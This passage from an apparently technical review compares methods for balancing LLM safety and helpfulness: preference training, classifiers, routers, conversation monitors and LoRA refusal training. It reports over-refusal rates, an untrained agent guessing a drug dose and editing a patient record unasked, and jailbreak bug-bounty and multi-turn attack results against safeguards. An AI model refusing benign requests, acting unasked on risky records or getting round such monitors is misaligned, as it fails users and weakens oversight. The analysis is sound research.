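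The researchers also had GPT-5.1 compare answers directly, instructing it to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons across models and baselines, with win rates of 53% to 77%. With equal weights, it won five of eight, with rates of 47% to 71%. The published percentages are consistent with 166 judgements per comparison, which would give a margin of error of about 7.6 points. By that margin, RACO clearly won four of the eight comparisons at each weighting, and the rest are too close to call.

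### Training separately and combining

A weight fixed before training locks in one operating point per run. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, postpone the choice until training is over. A preference vector is a difference between the weights of two models, unlike a steering vector, which changes activations. The method works as follows:

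1. Use DPO to train four copies of a model: one to prefer helpful answers, one to prefer unhelpful answers, one to prefer harmless answers and one to prefer harmful answers. The opposing copies use the same data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.
2. Subtract the unhelpful copy's weights from the helpful copy's to get a helpfulness vector, and the harmful copy's from the harmless copy's to get a harmlessness vector.
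3. Add both vectors to the starting model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The two numbers $\eta$ set the strength of each vector. A developer can change them in seconds, so four training runs are enough to produce models at a grid of different settings. In the experiments, raising either number from −1 to 1 changed the scores smoothly.

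The main comparison used strengths of 1. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and refusals are the percentage of harmless factual questions that the model declined. Reward Soup trains one model per goal with reinforcement learning and averages their weights. BFPO and DPO-safe-first are single-run variants of DPO.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals (%) | Training time (hours) |
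|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 | 31 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 | 19 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5 | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 | 4 |

Preference vectors are both more helpful and more harmless than the two single-run DPO methods. Safe RLHF and Reward Soup are more harmless than preference vectors, but they produce more unnecessary refusals and take much longer to train. In human rankings of answers to 100 questions, preference vectors had a higher win rate than Reward Soup on helpfulness (77.5% against 38.4%) but a lower one on harmlessness (52.2% against 58.6%).

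The comparison also depends on the judge. For the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, preference vectors score better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness with GPT-4o as the judge. With the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, Safe RLHF is more harmless, by 5.04 to 3.59, but preference vectors are more helpful.

Liang and colleagues argue that the deliberately bad copies are necessary, because adding only the changes from the helpful and harmless copies gave worse results. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, helpfulness was 1.45 instead of 2.00 and harmlessness 1.27 instead of 3.25 on the reward and cost models' scales. But the comparison used a strength of 1 for both versions, and the full vector, which also subtracts the bad copies' changes, is longer. The weight changes for helpfulness and unhelpfulness point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.71. If they are equally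 long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector about 1.85 times as long as either. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the vector's greater length, and lengthening the simpler vector to match would test this.

Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can be badly misleading. Training the same model with reinforcement learning instead of DPO raised the reward and cost models' scores for both helpfulness (from 2.00 to 2.47) and harmlessness (from 3.25 to 5.93). But it also raised the share of the harmless factual questions that the model refused from 10.1% to 69.8%.

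### Protecting general abilities

Null-space policy optimization (NSPO; ICLR 2026), a method from the PolicyAlign comparison, keeps safety updates away from directions the model uses for general tasks. In a single layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, an update $\Delta$ changes the output from $Wx$ to $Wx + \Delta x$. If $\Delta x = 0$ for every input that arises in a general task, such as solving mathematics problems, the layer's output for those inputs stays the same. The directions that meet this condition form a null space.

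The projection reduces safety progress. If the best update for safety is (3, 4) and general tasks use the first direction, only (0, 4) remains. A step of the original length in that direction achieves four fifths of the original safety gain. If the update lay entirely in directions that general tasks use, nothing would remain.

The protection covers only the tasks that supplied the inputs. This may be why NSPO preserved LLaMA-3.2-3B's general ability but not its willingness to answer XSTest's safe prompts, since mathematics problems don't resemble questions about killing a Python process. Protecting such questions would require adding them to the inputs, but the safety updates may need some of the same directions that those questions use.

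The ability score doesn't show that the projection was necessary either. GRPO+Policy, a more ordinary form of reinforcement learning in the same comparison, scored slightly better on both ability and harm, though it answered fewer safe prompts in full.

### Training agents to use tools safely

The experiments described so far judged written answers. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley trained models to take actions. The test, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks in which one language model uses tools, a second simulates what the tools do, and a third scores the whole attempt for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

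Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and updated the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, score the 3,888 attempts. ToolEmu's instructions for scoring helpfulness were largely about whether the agent had completed the task *safely*, so Plaut removed every reference to safety. Plaut then built the DPO data by pairing attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least two points.

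Plaut used LoRA to train four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Each run used 72 tasks for training and the other 72 for testing, with three random splits. Models trained on one judge's scores were tested by the other, so they couldn't succeed merely by learning one judge's quirks. Plaut also tried two values of $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls how far a model can move from its starting point.

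The original models were already unsafe and usually acted at the first opportunity, although Plaut had expected them to be safe and helpfulness training to make them much less so. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness. The table averages the published scores over the four models and both judges, for the lower $\beta$, which lets training change the models more.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
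|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut used

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}{\text{safety after safety only} - \text{safety after helpfulness only}}.$$

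A value of 1 means the second stage undid nothing, and 0 means it undid everything. The table's figures give (2.24 − 1.48)/(2.39 − 1.48), or about 84%. The average was also 84% at the other $\beta$. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains remained after safety training.

All these results, including those from joint training, lie close to the downward-sloping line described earlier (R² = 0.77). The data contained attempts that scored well on both measures, including many by GPT-5.1, but the trained models didn't learn to act that way consistently.

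Safety may have persisted through helpfulness training only because the helpfulness training was ineffective. Plaut raises this explanation and doubts it but could not rule it out, and the table gives it some support. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness at 2.21, no higher than before. The original models may have had little room to improve, but after safety training lowered their helpfulness by 0.73, helpfulness training recovered only 0.14 of that.

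The test of joint training was also weaker than it looks. Each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores were averaged, and the joint data included a pair of attempts only if their averages differed by at least two points. An ideal attempt scores 3 for both, so its average is 3. A reckless but successful attempt typically scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, for an average of 1.5 or 2. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, for an average of 1.5. Both averages are less than two points below the ideal, so the joint data would usually leave out the comparisons that teach a model to prefer safe success to both recklessness and refusal. The remaining pairs would mostly compare good attempts with ones that were unsafe and failed.

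Partly because of this filter, there were only 2,093 joint pairs from one judge and 3,580 from the other, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal. To compensate, Plaut trained on the joint pairs for three passes instead of one, but acknowledges that extra passes are no substitute for more data.

The line also doesn't show how much the results differed between judges. When GPT-5 mini did the testing, joint training at the lower $\beta$ raised safety by 0.65 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.19. When Qwen 3 32B did the testing, safety rose by 0.92 and helpfulness fell by 0.90. The training data changed along with the judge, so either could explain the difference. A few runs tested by GPT-5 mini beat their original model on both measures. Phi 4, trained for helpfulness and then safety at the higher $\beta$, went from 1.30 to 2.02 on safety and from 2.20 to 2.30 on helpfulness.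 The same recipe with the judges reversed lowered its helpfulness from 2.67 to 1.81, so this isn't a clear Pareto improvement.

Plaut also cautions that the study covers only one benchmark, one training method and four fairly weak models. A higher-rank version of LoRA, which trains more parameters, gave similar results, with an R² of 0.75 and persistence of 80% and 92%. Full fine-tuning didn't fit in the available memory, and the experiments had already taken the equivalent of about 400 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

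### Conflict inside reward models

One possible cause of the trade-off is that the two goals interfere inside the reward model, which scores answers. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on only the helpfulness part of the 2022 Anthropic preference data, only the harmlessness part, or both. They used six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with three random seeds each. The table gives the percentage of XSTest comparisons in which each type of reward model chose the right answer.

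| Training data | Model should refuse | Model should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 |

The models trained on a single goal mostly learned to favour either refusals or answers, whatever the request. Models trained on both goals were less accurate on each half than the better single-goal model, but much more accurate overall than either one.

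The researchers then took all the comparisons that at least one specialist judged correctly and measured how many the mixed model also got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures overstate the conflict. If two specialists guessed independently between two options, at least one would be right on 75% of the comparisons, and a mixed model that also guessed would get half of those right. The 57% can therefore partly reflect weak models that often guess.

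On several tests of answers that look good but don't follow the instructions, retention was about 24%, far below chance. The helpfulness specialist was misled by these answers, the harmlessness specialist usually wasn't, and the mixed model behaved like the helpfulness specialist. In these cases, the data meant to teach harmlessness contained something useful for helpfulness that mixed training lost.

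Tanwar and Atanasova also compared the 10% most active neurons, the individual units of a network, in each specialist. They found an overlap of about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model reduced its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one specialist changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

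To see whether the shared neurons' effects aligned or conflicted, the researchers copied those neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each test +1 if both specialists' activations changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, which suggests conflict, but only −0.04 on helpfulness tests, which is close to no effect.

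This can't explain all the trade-offs in training. Safe RLHF avoids the problem at the scoring stage by using two separate models. RACO, preference vectors and Plaut's experiments use DPO, which has no separate reward model and which the study didn't examine. Model size also matters. No GPT-2 or SmolLM2 model has more than two billion parameters, and in 2022 Bai and colleagues found that a 52-billion-parameter reward model handled mixed data much better than small ones did.

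### Whether the prompts set a ceiling

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to the training prompts. They argue that a purely harmful request leaves no room for a helpful answer and a purely benign one teaches nothing about safety, so no amount of training on such prompts can produce answers that score highly on both.

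The evidence comes from sampling 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. On harmful prompts, more than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and taking more samples didn't change the distribution of scores much. If those are shares of all the answers, they would stay about the same whatever caused the low scores, because extra samples from the same model have the same distribution. A good model should also get low helpfulness scores on these prompts because it should refuse them, so part of the trade-off comes from how helpfulness is scored.

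The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with DPO and measured how often its answers were harmless and how often they were more helpful than the starting model's. The combined runs in the table used 64 samples per prompt.

| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
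| Both in sequence | 97.5 | 46.4 |
| Both at once | 99.4 | 54.3 |

Ordinary joint DPO, which trains on both goals at once, produced a Pareto improvement over the starting model, even with the single-purpose prompts that supposedly make the conflict unavoidable. The results were almost the same with 16 or 32 samples. However, joint training scored only 54.3 on helpfulness, compared with 68.3 for helpfulness training alone. Bad prompts could cause that gap, but so could the proportion of safety data in the training or the way the researchers chose the pairs.

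Their remedy, MORA, selects prompts on which the model does well on only one goal. Another language model merges each with a request of the opposite kind, for example a harmful question with a benign one. The model being trained answers several versions, and MORA keeps the version with the largest gap between its best acceptable answer and its worst unacceptable one. DPO then trains the model on those two answers. The researchers report that overall reward improved by an average of 4.6% when training on the goals together. The idea is plausible because a merged prompt gives the model practice at helping with one part of a request while declining another. That practice could be useful even if the prompts weren't the main cause of the trade-off.

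### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because they rest on different comparisons. The RACO paper claims that its front lies beyond those of rival methods, but moving along that front can still mean trading one goal for the other. Safe RLHF and the joint training by Huang and colleagues improved on both measures over a starting model that was harmful about half the time and had received no preference training. Plaut's models had already been through their developers' training. They were unsafe on the new tasks but fairly helpful, so they had much more room to improve on safety than on helpfulness.

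The tasks also differ. A chat model can decline a harmful request without being less helpful to honest users. On ToolEmu, most users are honest, and an agent that stops to ask a question typically scores one point lower for helpfulness than one that guesses and finishes the task. Only an agent that can find the missing information with its tools gets full marks for both safety and helpfulness, and smaller models may not be able to do this reliably.

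Researchers testing their own method also make many choices that can favour it. Chen and colleagues set RACO's correction limit $c$ separately for different models after a sweep, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. Researchers often give rival methods less attention, and Ma and colleagues found that several of their baselines did nothing until they retuned them. Safe RLHF beat every fixed weight in its own paper, but two years later, as a baseline for preference vectors, it refused a fifth of the harmless questions. That doesn't show which paper is right, since the later researchers also had a reason to favour their own method.

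Plaut had no such incentive, reported that the original hypothesis had failed, and published the score of every configuration, so readers can find the weaknesses described above. But neutrality doesn't guarantee good tuning, and weak training can also produce a negative result. The study is good evidence that standard DPO, applied without special care, can make agents safer but substantially less helpful. It provides little evidence about whether better joint data or methods such as RACO could avoid that loss. A more direct test would run those methods on ToolEmu, using joint data that include the missing comparisons and having someone other than the methods' inventors do the tuning.

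## Filters, routing and other interventions that leave the weights alone

Developers can also make a model safer without further training. They can block some requests, let a second system choose between answers, or add instructions during a conversation.

### Choosing a filter's threshold

A typical filter scores each request for how harmful it seems and blocks everything above a threshold. Suppose a filter gives these results at two thresholds:

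| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked (%) | Benign requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1.0 |

Neither setting dominates the other, and the thresholds between them fill in the rest of the filter's trade-off curve.

The share of traffic that is harmful doesn't affect the curve, but it does affect how many more benign requests are blocked for each additional harmful one when the threshold is lowered. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 then blocks 150 more harmful requests and 8,991 more benign ones, or about 60 benign requests for each harmful one. If 100,000 of the million were harmful, the same change would block 15,000 more harmful requests and 8,100 more benign ones, or about one benign request for every two harmful ones. Many safety tests contain similar numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so a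 low threshold blocks far fewer benign requests for each harmful one in those tests than it would on ordinary traffic.

### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic has published some of the few measurements from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. Another model generates the training examples, guided by a written list of permitted and forbidden content called the "constitution". The answer filter rescores the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

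The researchers tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many requests. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests it refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human testing results and the low refusal rate therefore come from different versions. Anthropic's later post *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions.

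*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the first design with three newer ones. One of these is a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. The final system is also a cascade, but its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations the protected model has already computed. Lower is better on every measure in the table. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

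| System | Computing (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests that refusals fell by about 87%. But the paper's own version of the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The simpler cascade refused even less than the final system, so the final system isn't better on every measure.

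The evidence that the final system is the hardest to attack is also weak. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the simpler cascade. At the cascade's rate, attackers would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty payments between tests. The researchers report that no one found a universal jailbreak for all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours.

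The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is low. It was measured over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and counts every flagged request, including any that were rightly refused. However, these classifiers cover only a narrow set of dangerous subjects that most users never ask about. If chemists and biologists sent 1% of requests and received all the refusals, 5% of their requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, when tested separately, flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

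### Routing between a helpful model and a safety rule

A filter can only replace a risky answer with a refusal, while a router chooses between two sources of answers. A router should do better than choosing at random. *Conformal Arbitrage* tests this with PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of about 90,000 prompts with two ready-made replies each. Annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 3. The experiment uses the 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful reply was less safe and the two severity ratings differed.

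For each pair, the router works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 scores both replies for helpfulness from 0 to 1, under instructions to ignore safety.
2. If one reply leads by more than a threshold $\lambda$, the router returns it.
3. Otherwise, a safety rule returns the reply with the lower severity rating.

With $\lambda = 0.62$, for example, the router returns the more helpful reply if the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, but applies the safety rule if they are 0.9 and 0.4. Raising $\lambda$ makes the router apply the safety rule more often.

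The developer sets a limit $\alpha$ on excess severity, which is how much more severe the chosen reply is than the safer one. The method then finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets this limit on a calibration sample. The table gives averages over 30 random splits of the data, each with 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing. The last column shows how often choosing randomly between GPT-4.1 and the rule would select the more helpful reply at the same average severity.

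| Setting | More helpful reply chosen (%) | Excess severity | Decided by the rule (%) | Coin flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 only | 51.9 | 0.676 | 0 | 51.9 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 47.5 | 0.571 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 32.5 | 0.245 | 71.7 | 28.8 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 21.4 | 0.080 | 91.8 | 19.9 |
| Safety rule only | 15.6 | 0 | 100 | 15.6 |

The router beat the coin flip at all six limits tested, but only by 1.2 to 3.7 points. One reason may be that GPT-4.1's helpfulness judgments matched the annotators' on only 51.9% of pairs, when guessing would have matched on 50%. The labels also seem inconsistent. The safety rule should never choose the more helpful reply in these pairs, but it did in 15.6% of them, so the annotators' choice of the safer reply must sometimes conflict with their severity ratings.

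### What the guarantee covers

The method comes with a statistical guarantee that the expected harm on a new request is at most $\alpha$. To provide it, calibration chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration pairs, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is their average harm and $B$ is the largest harm possible. The second term is a safety margin for the limited sample. With 500 pairs, a maximum of 3 and a limit of 0.3, the average harm in the sample has to be 0.295 or lower. (The published procedure sets $B$ to 1 even though excess severity can reach 3, but with 500 pairs this raises the permitted average by only 0.004.)

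The guarantee doesn't depend on how good GPT-4.1's scores are, but it does assume that harm has a maximum and never increases as $\lambda$ rises. It also assumes that the calibration pairs and the new request are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. This holds if new requests come from the same source as the old ones, but fails if users change their behaviour after release, for instance because attackers learn which requests get through.

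Like the limit in Safe RLHF, this one applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a few very harmful replies. The guarantee also covers harm only as the labels measure it. In the experiment, the safety rule could look up the annotators' severity ratings, but a chatbot's new answers have none. A model would have to estimate them, and its mistakes would fall outside the guarantee. The method chooses from a fixed list of replies, and using it on free text would require a new measure of harm.

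### A monitor for long conversations

Users can also pursue a harmful goal over several messages that look less harmful individually. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces TrajSafe, a monitor for such conversations. TrajSafe is a separate three-billion-parameter language model that reads the conversation before each reply. It can do nothing or send the assistant an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, suggest a safer goal or refuse.

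The researchers trained the monitor with reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for keeping the conversation harmless and half was for intervening sparingly. In a benign conversation, the monitor received the full reward for sparing intervention only if it never intervened. In a malicious one, it received that full reward for one or two interventions, progressively less for three or more, and none if it never intervened.

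The tests of TrajSafe used 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios, with another language model playing the user. Harm is the percentage of malicious conversations in which the assistant gave a harmful answer, and over-refusal is the percentage of benign conversations in which it refused unnecessarily. The table compares TrajSafe with GPT-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI, set to screen only the user's messages. Of the ready-made guardrails tested, this one had the lowest harm for all three assistants.

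| Assistant | Safeguard | Harm (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 86.36 | 8.90 |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 29.55 | 55.48 |
| | TrajSafe | 9.85 | 11.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 42.42 | 21.23 |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 14.39 | 62.33 |
| | TrajSafe | 0.76 | 21.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 14.39 | 12.33 |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 6.06 | 53.42 |
| | TrajSafe | 0.76 | 15.07 |

TrajSafe dominates the guardrail for every assistant. With Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusals rose from 13 to 17 of the 146 benign conversations, which is within sampling error. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini each gave harmful answers in one of 132 conversations (0.76%), while Llama-3.1-8B still did so in 13 (9.85%). Llama-3.1-8B also has a 9.85% harm rate with no monitor when the user states the whole harmful goal in one message.

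The comparison put the guardrails at a less obvious disadvantage. When one of them flagged a message, the test setup added a warning to the assistant's instructions instead of blocking the message, so the assistant could ignore the warning and comply. Blocking would probably have reduced harm, but it might have increased over-refusal further. The comparison also includes only one or two operating points for each guardrail. When GPT-oss-safeguard screened the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, over-refusal with Llama-3.1-8B fell to 32.19%, while harm rose to 37.12%.

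TrajSafe also had an advantage because it was trained on scenarios from the same sources as the test. On scenarios from an unrelated collection, AgentHarm, its harm rate with Llama-3.1-8B was 15.38%, against 32.69% for the guardrail and 73.08% for the model alone. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 52 scenarios, and the results don't include over-refusal. The monitor still seems clearly better than the guardrail at reducing harm, but real attackers could adapt to it in ways that a scripted simulated user does not.

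### Rewriting requests and answers

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover helpfulness that a cautious model has lost. The model first rewrites a sensitive request to bring out a plausible legitimate need, under guidelines drawn from moral philosophy, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that only the prevention of harm to others justifies restriction. It then revises its original answer to meet that need safely. The inference-time version stops there and changes no weights. The full version uses LoRA to fine-tune the model on its own revised answers, so that it learns to give them directly.

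The researchers tested seven models on two sets of mostly sensitive prompts, and a judge model compared each revised answer with the original. The inference-time version made six of the seven more helpful on both sets. Qwen3.5 27B gained the most. Its revised answers won 70.1% of comparisons on one set and lost 3.7%. Mistral 7B got worse, winning 22.9% and losing 55.2%, apparently because it mostly repeated its original answers. On harmlessness, 90.6% to 100% of comparisons were ties, depending on the model and the prompts.

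After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B won 89.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 9.1%. Neither Mistral model improved. The judge again found nearly all of the models about as harmless as before. Part of Llama's gain may come from the training data, because the researchers kept only the revised answers that this same judge had preferred. Two other judges, which had no part in that selection, agreed with the first judge on 74% to 92% of helpfulness comparisons.

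Ties with the original model are weak evidence of safety. In a check on 50 pairs, the judge agreed with most human raters on 81.6% of harmlessness comparisons. Since the judge almost always called a tie, the raters probably saw a difference in safety more often than it did. In absolute tests of the fine-tuned models, compliance with HarmBench's 400 harmful requests ranged from 0.25% for Qwen3.5 27B to 38.8% for Mistral 7B. The published table has no rates for the original models, so readers can't tell from it whether SHARD changed compliance. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the five models tested refused 81.5% to 95.5%, and another classifier rated nearly all of their remaining answers safe.

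On the most harmful prompts, the inference-time version of SHARD won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4%, by offering a safe alternative where the original model typically refused. On prompts that annotators had rated benign, it won 31.9% and lost 32.0%. SHARD therefore makes refusals more useful, much as safe-completion training does, but there is little evidence that it reduces over-refusal of harmless requests.

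Revising the answer matters more than rewriting the request. Without the request-rewriting step, the method won 70.3% of comparisons on one prompt set with Qwen3.5 27B, compared with 68.9% for the full method. Without the answer-revising step, it won only 20.9%.

### Time, computing and a second model

A plot of harmlessness against helpfulness doesn't show how long these methods take to run. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same hardware, Guo and colleagues measured an average of 9.6 seconds per turn without a safeguard, 12.9 with TrajSafe and 18.3 with GPT-oss-safeguard. TrajSafe still dominates GPT-oss-safeguard when time is added as a third measure. Neither safeguard could dominate the unprotected model, however safe and helpful it was, because the unprotected model is the fastest.

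Training can avoid the delay, but it may reduce the model's abilities. Qwen3-4B scored 72.1% on MMLU by itself, 71.9% with TrajSafe, and 63.1% in a version trained for safety with reinforcement learning. The comparison is incomplete because the study didn't report that version's harm rate on the same conversations. SHARD involves a similar choice. Its inference-time version has the model write an answer, a new request and a revised answer, while the fine-tuned version writes one answer and needs extra computing only during training. A steering vector needs no second model and very little computing, but a strong one can damage the model's general ability.

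Cascades reduce the running cost because the expensive classifier sees only part of the traffic. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's simpler cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it from the first stage. The final system's probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth as much. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining a probe with a language-model classifier achieved most of the classifier's performance with little more compute than the probe alone.

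Anthropic now estimates the overhead at roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on specialised chips. The low figure depends on access to the protected model's activations, which developers who use a model through an API usually don't have. These developers have to pay for a separate model that reads every message, as TrajSafe does.

Other safeguards still take a lot of compute. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in external deployment, which the company says requires significant compute. OpenAI also has a slower model that reasons about safety, and it uses smaller classifiers to decide what that model should examine. To reduce delays, it sometimes runs the slower check in parallel with the conversation, so a user may read a harmful answer before the check flags it.

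## Experiments that vary how many parameters are trained

A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning can change every one of them. LoRA corrects such a matrix $W$ with the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

Here $r$ is the rank, $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and the developer fixes $\alpha$ in advance. At rank 1, $A$ and $B$ together contain 8,192 numbers, 1/2,048 as many as $W$. A steering vector at one layer contains 4,096 numbers.

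A rank-1 correction works much like a steering vector. $A$ measures how far the input points in one direction, and $B$ adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to that measurement. Ordinary steering adds its vector regardless of the input, while a rank-1 correction can add a large amount of its vector on harmful requests and almost none on benign ones.

If a model needs only a few such directions to refuse harmful requests, LoRA should be able to teach refusal without affecting most other abilities. In most experiments that compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, the models trained with LoRA did lose less ability. But the two kinds of training usually differed in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much the number of trained weights mattered.

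### Refusal training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported in *Safety Tax* (2025) that using full fine-tuning to train such models to refuse harmful requests made them substantially worse at reasoning. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same kind of training data but replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA.

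The experiments started from three open models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by the one-sentence thought "I should not answer this question!"

The researchers measured safety with 310 StrongREJECT requests and the BeaverTails questions, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They measured reasoning with GPQA, the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, and the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Each model answered every reasoning question eight times, and its score was the average share of correct answers. The researchers tested a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

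Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but less accurate. LoRA at rank 1 made them about as safe while keeping their reasoning accuracy close to that of the original models. The 14B model lost a little accuracy on AIME and on programming, the 8B model lost a little on AIME, and the 7B model improved slightly. The pattern was the same on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails. The scores appear only in plots, so readers can't calculate exact differences.

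The researchers then used the 14B model to look for the smallest number of trained parameters that would be enough. They had applied LoRA only to the MLP layers, which transform the activations at each position in the text separately. At rank 1, this trains about 2.7 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model. Each MLP layer contains three matrices, and training only one of them, the up-projection, worked about as well as training all three, and better on programming. Training the up-projection in only the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers reduces the number of trained parameters to about 300,000. This matched training in all layers on AIME and GPQA and was slightly worse on programming.

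Higher ranks didn't improve the trade-off. Rank 1 had the best Pareto front on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. The order of the ranks is less certain than the main result, because each front comes from ten checkpoints and tends to include those that scored well by chance. On AIME, one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

### A theorem about excess rank

To explain the result, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler system, a linear map that already performs one task (representing reasoning) and must learn another (representing safety). The inputs for the two tasks carry their signals in perpendicular directions, with a little noise in all other directions. $C$ is the loss on a task when the map has completely forgotten that task and always outputs zero.

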